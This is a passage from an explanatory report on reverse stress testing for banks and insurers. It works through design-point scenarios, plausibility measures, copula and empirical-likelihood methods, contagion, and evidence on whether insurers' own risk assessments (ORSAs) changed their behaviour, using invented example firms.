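*d*(*x*\*) = *k* / √(*a*′*Sa*)

The quantity *a*′*Sa* is the variance of the bank's loss, so the distance is *k* measured in standard deviations of the loss. The list *Sa* contains each factor's covariance with the loss, so each factor moves in proportion to that covariance. Even a factor with no direct effect on the loss can move if it is correlated with factors that have one.

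For this bank, *Sa* = (3 + 0.5 × 2, 0.5 × 3 + 2) = (4, 3.5), and *a*′*Sa* = 3 × 4 + 2 × 3.5 = 19. This gives:

*x*\* = 12 × (4, 3.5) / 19 ≈ (2.53, 2.21)

*d*(*x*\*) = 12 / √19 ≈ 2.75

A normal variable exceeds its average by at least 2.75 standard deviations about once in 340 draws, so under the model the bank's chance of failure is 1 in 340 a year. Each of the five scenarios below costs the bank €12 billion.

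| Scenario | Business failures | Fall in house prices | Distance | Density compared with the design point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design point | 2.53 | 2.21 | 2.75 | 1 |
| Equal shocks | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.77 | 0.95 |
| Mainly house prices | 2 | 3 | 3.06 | 0.42 |
| Business failures only | 4 | 0 | 4.62 | about 1/970 |
| House prices only | 0 | 6 | 6.93 | about 1/600,000,000 |

Firms commonly stress one factor at a time, as McNeil (2012) notes in *Multivariate Stress Testing for Solvency*. For this bank, that method finds only the two least plausible scenarios in the table. How much less plausible they are than the design point depends on the assumed distribution. The density at (4, 0) is about 970 times lower than at the design point under the normal distribution, but about 18 times lower under a Student *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variances and correlation, which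 gives extreme shocks more probability.

Breuer and colleagues recommend that a bank stressing only some of its factors set the others to their expected values given the stressed ones. If business failures rise by 4 and the correlation is 0.5, the expected fall in house prices is 2. The scenario (4, 2) is at a distance of 4, so it is more plausible than (4, 0), which leaves house prices unchanged. It is also more severe, costing the bank €16 billion instead of €12 billion.

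### The effect of the correlation

The bank may not know the correlation well. The correlation matters most under stress, but the Basel Committee found that statistical relationships tend to break down in those conditions.

| Correlation | Design point | Distance | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.77, 1.85) | 3.33 | about 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.5 | (2.53, 2.21) | 2.75 | about 1 in 340 |
| 0.8 | (2.44, 2.34) | 2.52 | about 1 in 170 |

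A board that assumed no correlation when the true correlation was 0.8 would underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of about 13, but its design point would still describe a year with large shocks to both risks. In this example, the scenario is much more reliable than its estimated probability.

### Worst cases within a plausible region

Breuer and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, fixing a maximum distance *h* and searching for the most damaging scenario within it. For a linear loss, the largest damage is *h*√(*a*′*Sa*). With *h* = 2.75, the bank above loses €12 billion at the same design point as before. A board can use this forward search to find how much it could lose in a shock of given plausibility, and the reverse search to find how plausible a fatal shock is.

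One test of the method used an invented portfolio of loans worth €1 million to 100 borrowers, with an expected profit of about €16,000. In one version, the borrowers had weak credit ratings and owed Swiss francs. A 3% fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42, reduced the expected profit only to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced an expected loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that the rules required. Testing only the fall in GDP would have made the portfolio look safe, because the main danger was a rise in the franc, which increased what borrowers owed in euros and caused more of them to default.

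The distance of 5.42 depends on the reference distribution. On the long British record that Haldane used, a 3% fall in GDP is less than two standard deviations below average. A search can cover every scenario within the chosen region and still miss a danger that the model wrongly places outside it.

How a bank defines the region also matters. Earlier researchers used the region that contained a fixed share of all possible shocks, such as 95%. Breuer showed in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss* that, with this definition, the maximum loss grows when a risk manager adds factors that have nothing to do with the portfolio. In an example from Breuer and colleagues, a manager who uses 310 factors finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large as a manager who uses 150 factors for the same bonds.

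The same thing happens to the bank above. With two factors, the 95% region extends to a distance of 2.45 and the worst loss within it is €10.7 billion, which the bank survives. Adding a third, irrelevant factor extends the region to 2.80 and raises the worst loss to €12.2 billion, so the bank fails. Fixing the distance instead of the probability avoids this problem.

Hurlin and colleagues' plausibility score has a similar weakness, because it is the probability of any shock at least as far from the average as the design point, in any direction, including a boom. For this bank, the score is about 1 in 44 with two factors and 1 in 18 with three, while the chance of failure is 1 in 340 in both cases. The score is therefore not the chance of failure, and scores from models with different numbers of factors are not comparable.

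### Insurers and the most likely ruin event

McNeil and Smith (2012), in *Multivariate stress scenarios and solvency*, adapted the idea to insurers and to distributions without elliptical contours. They measured plausibility by half-space depth. With two factors, a scenario's depth is the smallest probability that can lie on one side of a straight line drawn through it. Scenarios far from the average have low depth.

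Their forward test takes all scenarios above a chosen depth and finds the one that leaves the insurer with the lowest net assets, which they called the "least solvent likely event". The reverse test takes all scenarios that ruin the insurer and finds the most plausible one, the "most likely ruin event". For the bank above, the breaking scenarios are all those on one side of a straight line, so the depth of the design point equals the chance of failure, 1 in 340. The depth of (4, 0) is about 1 in 520,000.

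McNeil also showed that, if losses are linear, the square-root rule for combining risks in the Solvency II standard formula gives the worst loss within an ellipse of scenarios, so each total corresponds to a particular scenario. The invented insurer of the previous section had an SCR of √(28² + 96²) = 100, which corresponds to a flood loss of about 8 and other losses of about 92. After drawing its flood map and reducing its allowance for pensions, the insurer put its own need at √(95² + 81²) ≈ 125, which corresponds to a flood loss of about 72 and other losses of about 53. A board could discuss that scenario more easily than the total of 125. But McNeil warned that the linear and elliptical assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and that the rule can understate risk when losses are not linear.

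Grundke (2011) worked on reverse stress tests with bottom-up models, which calculate a bank's total loss from its individual loans and securities. According to Zhou and Nolde's *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024), he defined the bad outcome through the bank's economic capital requirement, the amount of capital it needs according to its own model. This measure is closer to how a bank judges its solvency than a loss on one portfolio is, but Zhou and Nolde find it harder to use when estimating scenarios from data.

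### The most likely failure and the average failure

A bank could also take the average of all its breaking scenarios. This average is more severe than the design point because it includes scenarios with losses well above the threshold. For the bank above, the average scenario is (2.80, 2.45), compared with a design point of (2.53, 2.21), and the average loss is about €13.3 billion.

Glasserman and colleagues (2015) worked out how the most likely scenario relates to the average one for very large losses. Under a normal distribution, the gap between them becomes negligible relative to the size of the shocks. Under a *t* distribution with *v* degrees of freedom, the most likely scenario is the average one multiplied by (*v* − 1)/*v*. They found that market data often fit a *v* of 5 to 7, which gives a multiplier of 0.80 to 0.86. With *v* = 5, the average scenario is 25% more severe than the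 most likely one.

This relationship lets a bank estimate the design point from past data without estimating a covariance matrix. The bank keeps only the periods in which its portfolio would have lost at least *k*. It then considers every weighted average of those periods and scores each set of weights by how even it is. With two past periods, equal weights score (2 × 0.5) × (2 × 0.5) = 1, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 score 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. The averages with high enough scores form a confidence region, which the bank multiplies by (*v* − 1)/*v*. The advantage of this technique, called empirical likelihood, is that the region takes its shape from the data, including any lopsidedness.

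Glasserman and colleagues applied the method to a basket of currencies, half in British pounds and the rest split equally among the Australian dollar, the euro, the yen and the Swiss franc. In the most likely scenario for a large monthly loss, the pound fell by 4.4% against the US dollar and the yen rose by 1.0%. The scenario included the yen's rise, even though it earned the portfolio money, because the yen had tended to rise when the pound fell sharply.

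There is reason to doubt the details, because Glasserman and colleagues used the worst 5% of months between February 2000 and December 2011, which is only about seven months for five currencies. In their simulations with five factors, 95% confidence regions contained the true design point only 25% to 31% of the time with ten observations, and about 94% of the time with 500. The method also needs some past losses as large as *k*, and few banks have data on losses large enough to make them fail. Glasserman and colleagues suggested estimating the average at several smaller thresholds and extrapolating.

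An average can also mislead when a portfolio has two opposite ways to lose money. Zhou and Nolde studied a real portfolio of five currencies in which large losses sometimes came with a rise in the Canadian and Australian dollars and sometimes with a fall. The average of these opposite scenarios could be a calm day on which the portfolio loses nothing. A search for the single most likely scenario would find one of the two dangers but miss the other.

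### Several scenarios in place of one

Kopeliovich and colleagues (2015) also looked for likely scenarios at a given level of loss, but wanted a set of them. According to Hurlin and colleagues, the scenarios should be relatively likely and sufficiently different from one another, and should not leave out severe outcomes. Glasserman and colleagues also warned that relying on a single scenario, even the most likely one, could mislead.

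Hurlin and colleagues propose building such a set by keeping every breaking scenario whose density is close enough to that of the design point. If the bank above accepts any scenario with at least half that density, its choices at a loss of exactly €12 billion run from (2.06, 2.91) to (2.99, 1.51). The first is mainly a housing crash and the second mainly a wave of business failures. The model gives little reason to prefer either, so the board could reasonably study both and choose between them by relevance or by what it could do about them.

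### The objection about units

The density of a scenario depends on the scale used to measure each risk factor. Switching from percentages to basis points doesn't move the design point, because it changes the density by the same proportion everywhere. But switching from a rate to its logarithm can move it, because boxes of equal size on one scale have different sizes on the other.

Suppose the first factor in the example is the logarithm of the business failure rate, and one standard deviation multiplies the rate by 2.7. A second analyst uses the same probability model but measures the rate itself. The density on her scale is the old density multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(−*x*₁), which gives more weight to smaller shocks to business failures. On the original scale, her design point is (2.37, 2.45) instead of (2.53, 2.21). The larger shock is now to house prices, although the two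 analysts agree on the probability of every event. If one standard deviation multiplies the rate by only 1.65, the design point moves less, to (2.45, 2.33).

The choice of scale matters less for more extreme losses. If the bank failed only at a loss of €24 billion, the original design point would be twice as far out, at (5.05, 4.42), but the change of scale would move it by the same small amount as before. Deo (2026) proves a more general result in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*. He converts each factor to a scale based on the probability of exceeding each value. That probability is the same whether an analyst starts from a rate or its logarithm. Given a large enough loss, the factors on this scale are very likely to be close to the most likely combinations.

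Deo's result assumes that extreme shocks become rare quickly, as they do under a normal distribution. Glasserman and colleagues found that under a *t* distribution, the spread of the other factors grows in proportion to the shock. As losses become more extreme, the breaking scenarios therefore do not cluster more tightly around the design point relative to its size. They also found that *t* distributions often fit market data well, so this reply may be weakest in the cases where banks most need it.

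Another reply is to use depth, which is a probability and so has a meaning that density lacks. But depth can also change with the choice of scale, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale is a curve on the original scale. Depth and density give the same contours for elliptical distributions but not necessarily for skewed ones, as Giorgi and McNeil (2016) note in *On the computation of multivariate scenario sets*.

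The chance of failure does not depend on the scale, and both analysts would put it at 1 in 340. A bank can also state which scale it used and repeat the search on another. If the two design points lead the board to the same weaknesses, the objection matters little in practice. Here they do, because on either scale the bank fails in a year that is bad for both businesses and homeowners.

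## Methods for whole banks, non-linear losses and uncertain models

The formula for the design point works when losses are linear, the bank knows the distribution of shocks, and one scenario can represent all the likely ways to fail. A real bank may track hundreds of risk factors, have losses that grow faster than the shock, and fail in very different circumstances. When many banks sell assets at once, they also push down the prices of the assets they still hold. Each of these problems needs a different method.

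### Too many factors to search

Without the formula, a bank has to search for scenarios that would break it. If it tries 20 values for each of 4 factors, it must calculate 160,000 scenarios. With 12 factors, the number rises to about 4 quadrillion.

*A macroeconomic reverse stress test* (Grundke and Pliszka, 2015; published in a journal in 2018) studies a bank that borrows short-term and lends long-term. It uses principal component analysis to replace many factors that move together with a few combinations of them. Interest rates suit this method because rates for different periods usually rise and fall together. One combination might describe a rise in all rates, and another a rise in short-term rates relative to long-term ones. An earlier version, *Empirical implementation of a quantitative reverse stress test for defaultable fixed-income instruments* (Grundke and Pliszka, 2013), adds an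 economic indicator and a hidden factor common to all borrowers. Together, these determine how the value of borrowers' assets changes, and so how many borrowers default.

The method can discard an important combination because it ranks combinations by how much they usually move, not by how much they cost the bank. Suppose the general level of rates typically moves by 1 percentage point a year and the gap between two rates by 0.1 points. If the bank loses €1 billion per point on the level and €20 billion per point on the gap, a typical move in the level costs it €1 billion and a typical move in the gap costs it €2 billion. An analyst who kept only the largest movements would still drop the gap. Grundke and Pliszka warned that errors in the model and its estimates make numerous robustness checks necessary.

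### Two opposite ways to lose money

Zhou and Nolde found opposite kinds of loss in a five-currency portfolio, one of three they obtained from a bank. The other two had 4 and 18 currencies. The data covered 3,078 days from August 2008 to June 2020. Zhou and Nolde modelled the currencies with a vine copula. A copula describes how factors move together, separately from how widely each one moves, and a vine copula builds that description from pairs. One pair of currencies can therefore tend to crash together while another is only loosely connected. There are about 4 × 10⁵¹ ways to arrange the pairs for 18 variables, so the software starts with the strongest links instead of trying every arrangement.

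For the five-currency portfolio, they split the days into two groups by whether losses came with rises or falls in the currencies, and looked for the most likely loss-making scenario in each. Most days in the smaller group came from the winter of 2015–16 and the first months of the Covid pandemic. When they pooled the days instead, the vine method produced a scenario close to that of the larger group and missed the smaller group's scenario. The averaging method of Glasserman and colleagues produced a scenario between the two, which would not have caused a loss as large as they had specified.

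Even when there is only one danger, a computed scenario can fall short of the required loss. Zhou and Nolde drew 500 simulated samples of 3,000 observations each from a distribution whose true design point they knew. Their two most accurate methods had a typical error of under 2% for the main factor, compared with 7.6% for Glasserman and colleagues' method. But the scenarios from those two methods produced the required loss in only about 47% of samples, because an unbiased estimate is too mild about half the time. A cruder version, which overstated the shocks by about 2%, produced it in 95%. A bank should therefore run its computed scenario through its own loss model and enlarge the shocks if the loss is too small.

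These tests concerned daily trading losses, not the failure of a bank. The more extreme of the two thresholds was the worst 0.1% of days, only about three days in the sample. Zhou and Nolde also acknowledged that they fitted their model to all the data, which may make it describe ordinary days better but extreme days worse.

### From a geopolitical shock to a capital ratio

Hurlin and colleagues connect the search to the ratio that supervisors watch. Their framework covers a bank's loans to companies and includes a geopolitical shock as a risk factor. They suggest measuring that shock with Caldara and Iacoviello's index, which counts newspaper articles about wars, terrorism and international tensions. They give no results for a real bank, so the example below uses an invented one.

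The bank has lent companies €100 billion. It has CET1 capital of €12 billion and risk-weighted assets of €80 billion, for a ratio of 15%. In an ordinary year, 1% of its borrowers default and it loses 40% of what they owe. Write *g* for the geopolitical shock and *x* for a fall in economic output, both in standard deviations, and suppose they have a correlation of 0.5. The probability of default, *PD*, follows:

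ln(*PD* / (1 − *PD*)) = ln(0.01 / 0.99) + 0.25*g* + 0.25*x*

Each extra standard deviation of either shock multiplies the odds of default by about 1.28, so losses grow faster than the shocks do. The example also assumes that each standard deviation adds 1 percentage point to the share of a defaulted loan that the bank loses. Risk-weighted assets rise by €8 billion for each percentage point added to the default rate, because the surviving loans also become riskier. The bank then searches for the most plausible pair of shocks that reduces its ratio by 300 basis points, to 12%.

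| | Ordinary year | Design point |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical shock | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fall in output | 0 | 2.0 |
| Probability of default | 1% | 2.7% |
| Share of a defaulted loan that the bank loses | 40% | 44% |
| Loss beyond that of an ordinary year (€ billion) | 0 | 0.8 |
| CET1 capital (€ billion) | 12 | 11.2 |
| Risk-weighted assets (€ billion) | 80 | 93.5 |
| CET1 ratio | 15% | 12% |

The losses alone would reduce the ratio only to 14%. The other two percentage points of the fall come from the rise in risk-weighted assets, which a reverse test based only on losses would leave out.

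The example departs from Hurlin and colleagues' formulas in two places, the first of which is the loss. They subtract a tail loss from capital, meaning the loss that the bank would exceed only in a very bad outcome of the given scenario. They don't specify how bad, but Basel's formula for loan risk uses the worst 1 outcome in 1,000. At that level, and with a correlation of 0.2 between borrowers' assets, this bank's tail loss is €5.8 billion even in a year with no shock. Subtracting it lowers the ratio from 15% to 7.7%, so the search would return a breaking scenario with almost no shock. The table therefore subtracts only the loss beyond that of an ordinary year.

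The second departure is to set the threshold at 12%. The formula mentioned earlier in connection with recovery plans, which multiplies the starting ratio by 0.97, would put this bank's threshold at 14.55%, 45 basis points below the starting ratio. The design point would then be a shock of only 0.4 to each factor, and under the model the bank would cross the threshold in nearly one year out of three, compared with about once in 100 years at 12%. The alternative in a footnote to the version of 8 January 2026, reducing the amount of capital by 3%, has the same fault. The rest of the framework still works with the correct threshold.

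### A short list of different scenarios

When losses are non-linear, a search can stop at a scenario that is more plausible than its neighbours but less plausible than another one far away. Hurlin and colleagues therefore run the search from many starting points. They also consider small changes to the design point, but these only produce variations of one story, such as a trade war. The wider set of nearly as likely scenarios from the previous section may include a completely different story, as with the two kinds of loss in the currency portfolio.

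To cover different strengths of geopolitical shock, they fix *g* at several levels and find the most plausible fall in output that would still break the bank at each level. For the invented bank, this gives:

| Geopolitical shock | Fall in output | Distance from an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Without any geopolitical shock, only an extraordinary recession would make the bank fail. With a shock of 3, a fall in output of 1.0 would be enough, but the table shows 1.5 because the model predicts a fall of that size with such a shock. A board could discuss this table without understanding the search that produced it.

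The bank still has to cut thousands of candidate scenarios to a readable list. Hurlin and colleagues start with the design point and repeatedly add the candidate that differs most from those already on the list, until they have perhaps 5 to 12. This makes it harder for managers to pick several versions of the same comfortable scenario. But someone still has to decide how much less likely than the design point a scenario can be and still qualify, and the board won't see a dangerous scenario that falls just below that limit.

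### How little the model has to change

All these searches measure plausibility against a reference distribution that may be wrong. Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2019), in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, therefore looked for the smallest change to the probability model that would push a measure of risk past a critical level. The analyst gives the same simulated scenarios new weights, then examines which risk factors the new weights affect most.

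The bank in the previous section had a 1 in 340 chance of failing each year. Suppose its board accepts at most 1 in 200. The smallest change that breaches this limit multiplies the probability of every breaking scenario by 1.7 and reduces all the others by about 0.2%. A common measure of the size of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is:

0.005 × ln(0.005 / 0.00294) + 0.995 × ln(0.995 / 0.99706) ≈ 0.0006

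The divergence also determines how quickly data would distinguish the models. If the more dangerous model were true, each year of data would add 0.0006 on average to the logarithm of the odds in its favour, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 5,000 years. The bank therefore can't tell from its own record of survival whether it is within its limit.

The bank could still test the assumptions behind the model. Increasing the correlation between business failures and falls in house prices from 0.5 to 0.73 would also raise the bank's chance of failure to 1 in 200. The bank can check a correlation of 0.73 against its data and what happened in past recessions.

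The smallest change depends on how one measures it. Makam, Millossovich and Tsanakas (2026), in *Stress Testing with f-divergences*, extend the approach to a family of measures and use it for forward and reverse tests. Hurlin and colleagues object that Pesenti and colleagues' method puts less emphasis on identifying explicit scenarios. This is a drawback for a board that wants to know which event to prepare for, but a board also needs to know that its calculated chance of failure is fragile.

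### Losses that spread between banks

Suppose ten identical banks can each absorb a loss of €6 billion. Whenever they lose money, they all sell bonds to reduce their risk. For every €1 billion that each bank has lost, the sales push prices down enough to cost each of them another €0.4 billion, which leads to more sales. The total loss for each bank is:

initial loss × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = initial loss / (1 − 0.4)

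Each bank therefore fails after an initial loss of €3.6 billion. If the sales cost €0.8 billion instead of €0.4 billion, an initial loss of €1.2 billion would be enough. A bank that tested only itself would search for shocks of €6 billion and treat smaller ones as survivable. It would also struggle to estimate the €0.4 billion figure, which depends on what the other nine banks own and how they would react.

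Baes and Schaanning's *Reverse stress testing* (2023) designs scenarios for testing the whole financial system by applying reverse tests to fire sales and contagion. According to Hurlin and colleagues, this approach condenses many scenarios into a few families that people can interpret.

Losses also spread when a bank cannot repay other banks. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* (2017) starts from a system-wide loss and works backward through the loans between banks to the shocks that could have caused it. It uses the sizes of these shocks to rank banks by their importance to the system, which could help a supervisor see where a small loss would do the most harm. But the ranking relies on an estimated table of who has lent to whom, which an algorithm called RAS fills in to match each bank's total lending and borrowing. Many different tables fit the same totals, and a bank's importance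 could vary greatly between them.

### Beyond the worst event on record

A bank that has never failed has no data on its own failure. Two recent methods construct scenarios more severe than those in the data, in very different ways.

Deo enlarges past observations by multiplying the largest shock in each by a chosen factor and the smaller shocks by less. With a factor of 2, shocks of 3 and 1 in the same observation become 6 and about 1.4. He then keeps the enlarged observations that cause a large enough loss. In his experiments, he chose the smallest factor that left about 50 of them.

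He tested this on simulated data, using samples of 250 to 1,000 observations and a reference sample of a million. One test involved a reinsurance network of 30 firms and a large loss that occurred once in 1,000 draws. A rival method, which used the correct distribution for each risk but joined them with a normal copula, produced no such loss in 100,000 attempts. Deo's scenarios were close to the reference sample in the size of the losses and the number of firms in distress. He obtained similar results for a network of 30 banks in which unpaid debts spread from one to another.

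However, the normal copula was a weak benchmark. Deo generated his data from a distribution in which extreme shocks tend to occur together, which a normal copula largely rules out. A vine copula might have done much better. His method also assumes that the next disaster will be a larger version of something already in the data. If two shocks have only ever happened separately, enlarging the observations cannot produce a scenario in which they happen together.

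Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, divide a large fall into many small ones. They used five years of data on five market indices. To simulate a 30% fall in European shares over 63 trading days, they calculate the equivalent daily fall:

0.70^(1/63) − 1 ≈ −0.56%

In one version of the method, they find past days on which shares fell by about that much and average the other markets' moves on those days. They then generate daily returns around that average.

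Falls of 0.56% are common, so there are many days to learn from, but those days may be a poor guide to a crash, when different markets often start to move together. Sparviero and Viola recognise that the links between markets change under stress, and suggest using weekly falls instead, which here would be about 2.8%. In another experiment, they imposed an 11% fall on European government bonds over 58 days, modelled on conditions in late 2022. The median result was a 12% rise in European shares. That reflects the links in their data, but it would mislead a firm whose main danger is losing money on shares and bonds together. A further version, which only reuses past days, produced too narrow a range of results because it kept drawing the same few days.

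They also begin with a fall in one market rather than the failure of a firm. Their method completes a forward scenario by working out what else would probably happen. A bank would still need to search for the initial fall that would make it fail.

### Causes missing from the list

These methods can find only causes that someone has included among the risk factors. If the invented building society had searched only over commercial property and house prices, it would have found the combined slump and could have estimated its size much better than the board did. But it would have missed the fraud, the supplier's collapse and the online rivals, however long the search ran.

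Computed scenarios also contain more judgement than they seem to. In Mokinski's (2017) *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection*, the user writes a function that scores how harmful each candidate scenario would be. His example is a two-year recession in which the gap between short- and long-term interest rates narrows, so that banks suffer more defaults and earn less from lending. An experienced economist could have written the same story without a model. The calculation is more useful for deciding how large each shock should be and for finding combinations that people overlook, such as the yen rising as the pound fell in Glasserman and colleagues' currency portfolio.

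Experts can imagine a fraud that has never happened, but disaster myopia may lead them to dismiss it. They also tend to misjudge how likely several shocks are to occur together, which a model can calculate. A bank can combine expert judgement with a model by asking staff from different departments what could make it fail before anyone chooses the risk factors. It can then add some of those causes to the model, though the probability it assigns to a fraud will be little more than an informed guess.

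Even a rough estimate of a risk left out of the model can change the answer. The model of the bank with a 1 in 340 chance of failure included only business failures and falling house prices. If a fraud large enough to break the bank happens once in 200 years, its total chance of failure is about 1 in 126 a year, and fraud is the more likely cause, which the board could not have learned from a better model of house prices.

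## Whether the exercises changed what firms do: the evidence

A supervisor can easily find out whether a firm ran a reverse stress test or an ORSA, but will find it much harder to establish that the exercise made the firm safer. The evidence has four levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The table applies these levels to the invented insurer, which discovered from a map of its customers' homes that it had far more flood risk than the standard formula assumed.

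| Level | What it means for the invented insurer | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|---|
| The firm ran the exercise | It filed an ORSA | Supervisors' records |
| The firm ran it well | The ORSA included the map and a realistic estimate of the loss | Supervisors' reviews; comparisons between firms |
| The exercise changed a decision | The board cancelled the dividend and bought reinsurance because of the ORSA | Board minutes; comparisons with firms that had no ORSA |
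| The exercise reduced failures | Fewer insurers of this kind fail than would otherwise have failed | Failure rates over many years |

### How well insurers and banks ran the exercises

EIOPA (2017) reviewed the first ORSAs under Solvency II, using what supervisors in 31 European countries had observed up to the end of 2016. Most insurers had made good progress in setting up the process, and the vast majority had working internal procedures for it. Small insurers had more trouble, particularly with their written policies and the quality of their data.

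The supervisors were less satisfied with the content. Insurers did not always consider every potential risk, and many risk assessments had no link to the insurer's business model. Some reports left out the required comparison between the insurer's own risks and the assumptions of the standard formula, and some insurers relied on the formula to calculate their overall solvency needs. EIOPA expected every insurer's risks to differ at least slightly from the formula's assumptions, so an insurer that reported no difference had probably not looked for any.

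EIOPA also wanted insurers to improve their stress tests, including reverse stress tests. It called reverse testing good practice and encouraged small insurers to try it, even if they relied only on estimates or expert judgement. But EIOPA did not say in its review how many insurers ran a reverse test.

Insurers are more likely to improve if their supervisors tell them what is wrong. By the end of 2016, 23 of the 31 national supervisors had given feedback to individual insurers, 20 had given public feedback and 18 had done both. Six had therefore done neither, so an insurer in one of those countries could have filed a poor ORSA without being told it was poor.

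The review covers only the first year of the regime, and it uses words such as "majority" instead of counts. It is good evidence that many early ORSAs were weak, but it provides little evidence about how good they are a decade later.

Supervisors have less evidence on banks' own reverse stress tests, and at the time of the EBA's 2013 review, few national authorities enforced the guidelines on them. Researchers have mostly studied the scenarios that supervisors set. In *Feeling Stressed?*, Pantos (2025) examined the tests that the UK authorities designed for banks and insurers, and found problems with governance, data, modelling and the skills of participating firms. He did not cover the tests that firms design themselves, which are also much harder for outsiders to obtain.

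Insurers can disagree widely about how likely a scenario is, even when they all consider the same one. Infosecurity Magazine's *Regulator Stress Test Highlights Cyber Insurance Concerns* describes an exercise in which the PRA gave 17 general insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates three cyber scenarios: a cloud outage, a data theft and a widespread ransomware attack. Their estimates of how likely these were varied greatly, most of all for the outage and the theft.

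A board acts on a reverse stress test only if it thinks the danger is likely enough. Suppose the same cloud outage would make two insurers fail, and neither accepts a risk of failure above 1 in 200 a year. If one board puts the chance of the outage at 1 in 50 a year and the other at 1 in 500, only the first has to act. A supervisor who read only the second board's test might see nothing wrong with it.

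### The live test of British insurers in 2026

In May 2026 the PRA ran a live stress test of general insurers. It released the details in six instalments between 5 and 21 May, so that insurers had to respond as events unfolded. *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise* (Lister, 2026) lists the five scenarios: a North Atlantic hurricane, an earthquake in the Pacific Northwest, a British windstorm, a cyberattack on a supply chain and a fall in world markets. Insurers had until 31 July to file their final figures. The firms that the PRA planned to invite wrote more than 80% of the premiums in the general insurance market it regulates.

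The 25 insurers kept their required solvency levels but depended heavily on reinsurance and on support from their corporate groups, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). *Regulator finds general insurance resilient but flags data gaps* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the PRA also found weaknesses in cyber data.

This suggests that the insurers could survive these five events. It does not show that their ORSAs were the reason, since the PRA had no similar group of insurers without an ORSA to compare them with. Their dependence on reinsurance is also ambiguous. An insurer that assessed its flood risk carefully and bought cover, as the invented one did, would depend on its reinsurer in the test, but so would one that had never considered what would happen if its reinsurer could not pay. A supervisor could tell them apart by checking whether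 their reverse tests included the failure of a reinsurer or a parent company.

The test also partly measured the quality of the insurers' advisers. Lister works for Moody's, which selected and calibrated events for its clients as the PRA released each instalment. Insurers that used the same guidance may have made the same errors. After the cyber exercise, the PRA had already encouraged boards to understand the limits of models bought from outside firms.

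Outsiders will find it hard to investigate further, because the Bank of England planned to publish only aggregate findings. It did publish results for each firm in its 2025 test of life insurers.

### Whether the assessments changed decisions

EIOPA's review was most critical of how boards used the ORSA. Board members did not seem fully involved in it and did not challenge crucial parts of it. At most insurers, the board did not use the results in its strategic decisions. EIOPA concluded that insurers did not yet meet the legal requirement to do so. However, Solvency II had applied for only a year, and a board may need longer to act on its first report.

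The United States allows a more rigorous comparison because its states adopted the ORSA at different times and exempted small insurers. Six states adopted it in 2013, 13 in 2014, 15 in 2015, five in 2016 and ten in 2017. Researchers can therefore use a difference-in-differences design. They measure how much behaviour changed among insurers that had to run an ORSA and subtract the change among those that did not have to.

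Hills, Hribar and Krupa (2025), in *Can Enhanced Risk Information Increase Misconduct?*, applied this design to 1,254 yearly observations of 139 listed American insurers between 2007 and 2019. They looked at penalties for breaking insurance rules, for example by miscalculating claims, overcharging customers or misleading them about a policy. The table shows the share of yearly observations in which an insurer received at least one such penalty.

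| | Before the ORSA | After the ORSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers covered by the rule | 31.2% | 43.4% | +12.2 points |
| Exempt insurers | 2.8% | 2.0% | −0.8 points |

The difference between the two changes is 13.0 percentage points. Hills and colleagues then controlled for permanent differences between insurers, events that affected all of them in a given year, and characteristics such as size and profitability. This reduced the estimated effect to 6.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.6 to 10.2. The ORSA therefore seems to have changed insurers' behaviour, but not in the way supervisors wanted.

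Hills and colleagues think managers had overestimated the cost of misconduct. An insurer that delays claims keeps its customers' money invested for longer, but risks fines, lawsuits and a bad reputation. A manager who is unsure how large these costs are may stay well within the rules. Once the ORSA makes her estimate them, she may find that they are modest, since the median penalty for an insurance violation was only $15,000. One insurer's 2014 risk report, prepared for its ORSA, rated regulatory risk as medium in likelihood and low in impact. The increase in penalties was also concentrated among complex insurers, whose managers had the most to learn, and among insurers that had broken the rules before.

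The same study found that insurers became less risky for their shareholders after coming under the mandate. The standard deviation of their monthly share returns fell by about one percentage point, for example from 8% to 7%. Insurers may therefore have used their ORSAs to reduce one kind of risk while treating their customers worse.

Penalties followed similar trends for covered and exempt insurers before the mandate. The result would hold even if the two groups had later drifted apart for other reasons, by up to 1.25 times the largest such drift in the earlier years. But the exempt insurers are a poor comparison because they rarely received penalties. If regulators had become stricter with large insurers for reasons unrelated to the mandate, the figures could look much the same.

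Comparing states that adopted early with those that adopted late helps with this problem, but only for a few years. The increase in penalties became statistically significant two years after adoption and lasted for more than five. Only about 4% of the observations came from states that adopted in 2017, and from then on every covered insurer in the sample had an ORSA, so exempt insurers were the only comparison left for most of the period in which the effect appeared.

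Another possibility is that the ORSA helped regulators find misconduct that was already happening. An insurer sends its ORSA report only to its lead state, so Hills and colleagues looked at that state separately. Penalties there rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 points, compared with 5.3 points in other states. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because the two increases did not differ significantly. Penalties for other offences, such as breaches of safety or employment law, did not rise. That makes a general increase in enforcement less likely, although different regulators enforce those laws.

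The study may also have misclassified some insurers. It counted a company as covered if its total revenue was at least $500 million. But the model act sets separate thresholds for insurers and groups, so a group with $700 million of premium split equally between two insurers would be exempt. Such errors usually make a real effect look smaller.

The fall in share volatility has other possible causes. The sample includes the crisis of 2008, from which large and small insurers may have recovered at different speeds. Wu's research on capital regulation also describes a 2017 change that required property insurers to assess their catastrophe exposure with a 1-in-100-year scenario. If that change affected large insurers more, some of its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the ORSA.

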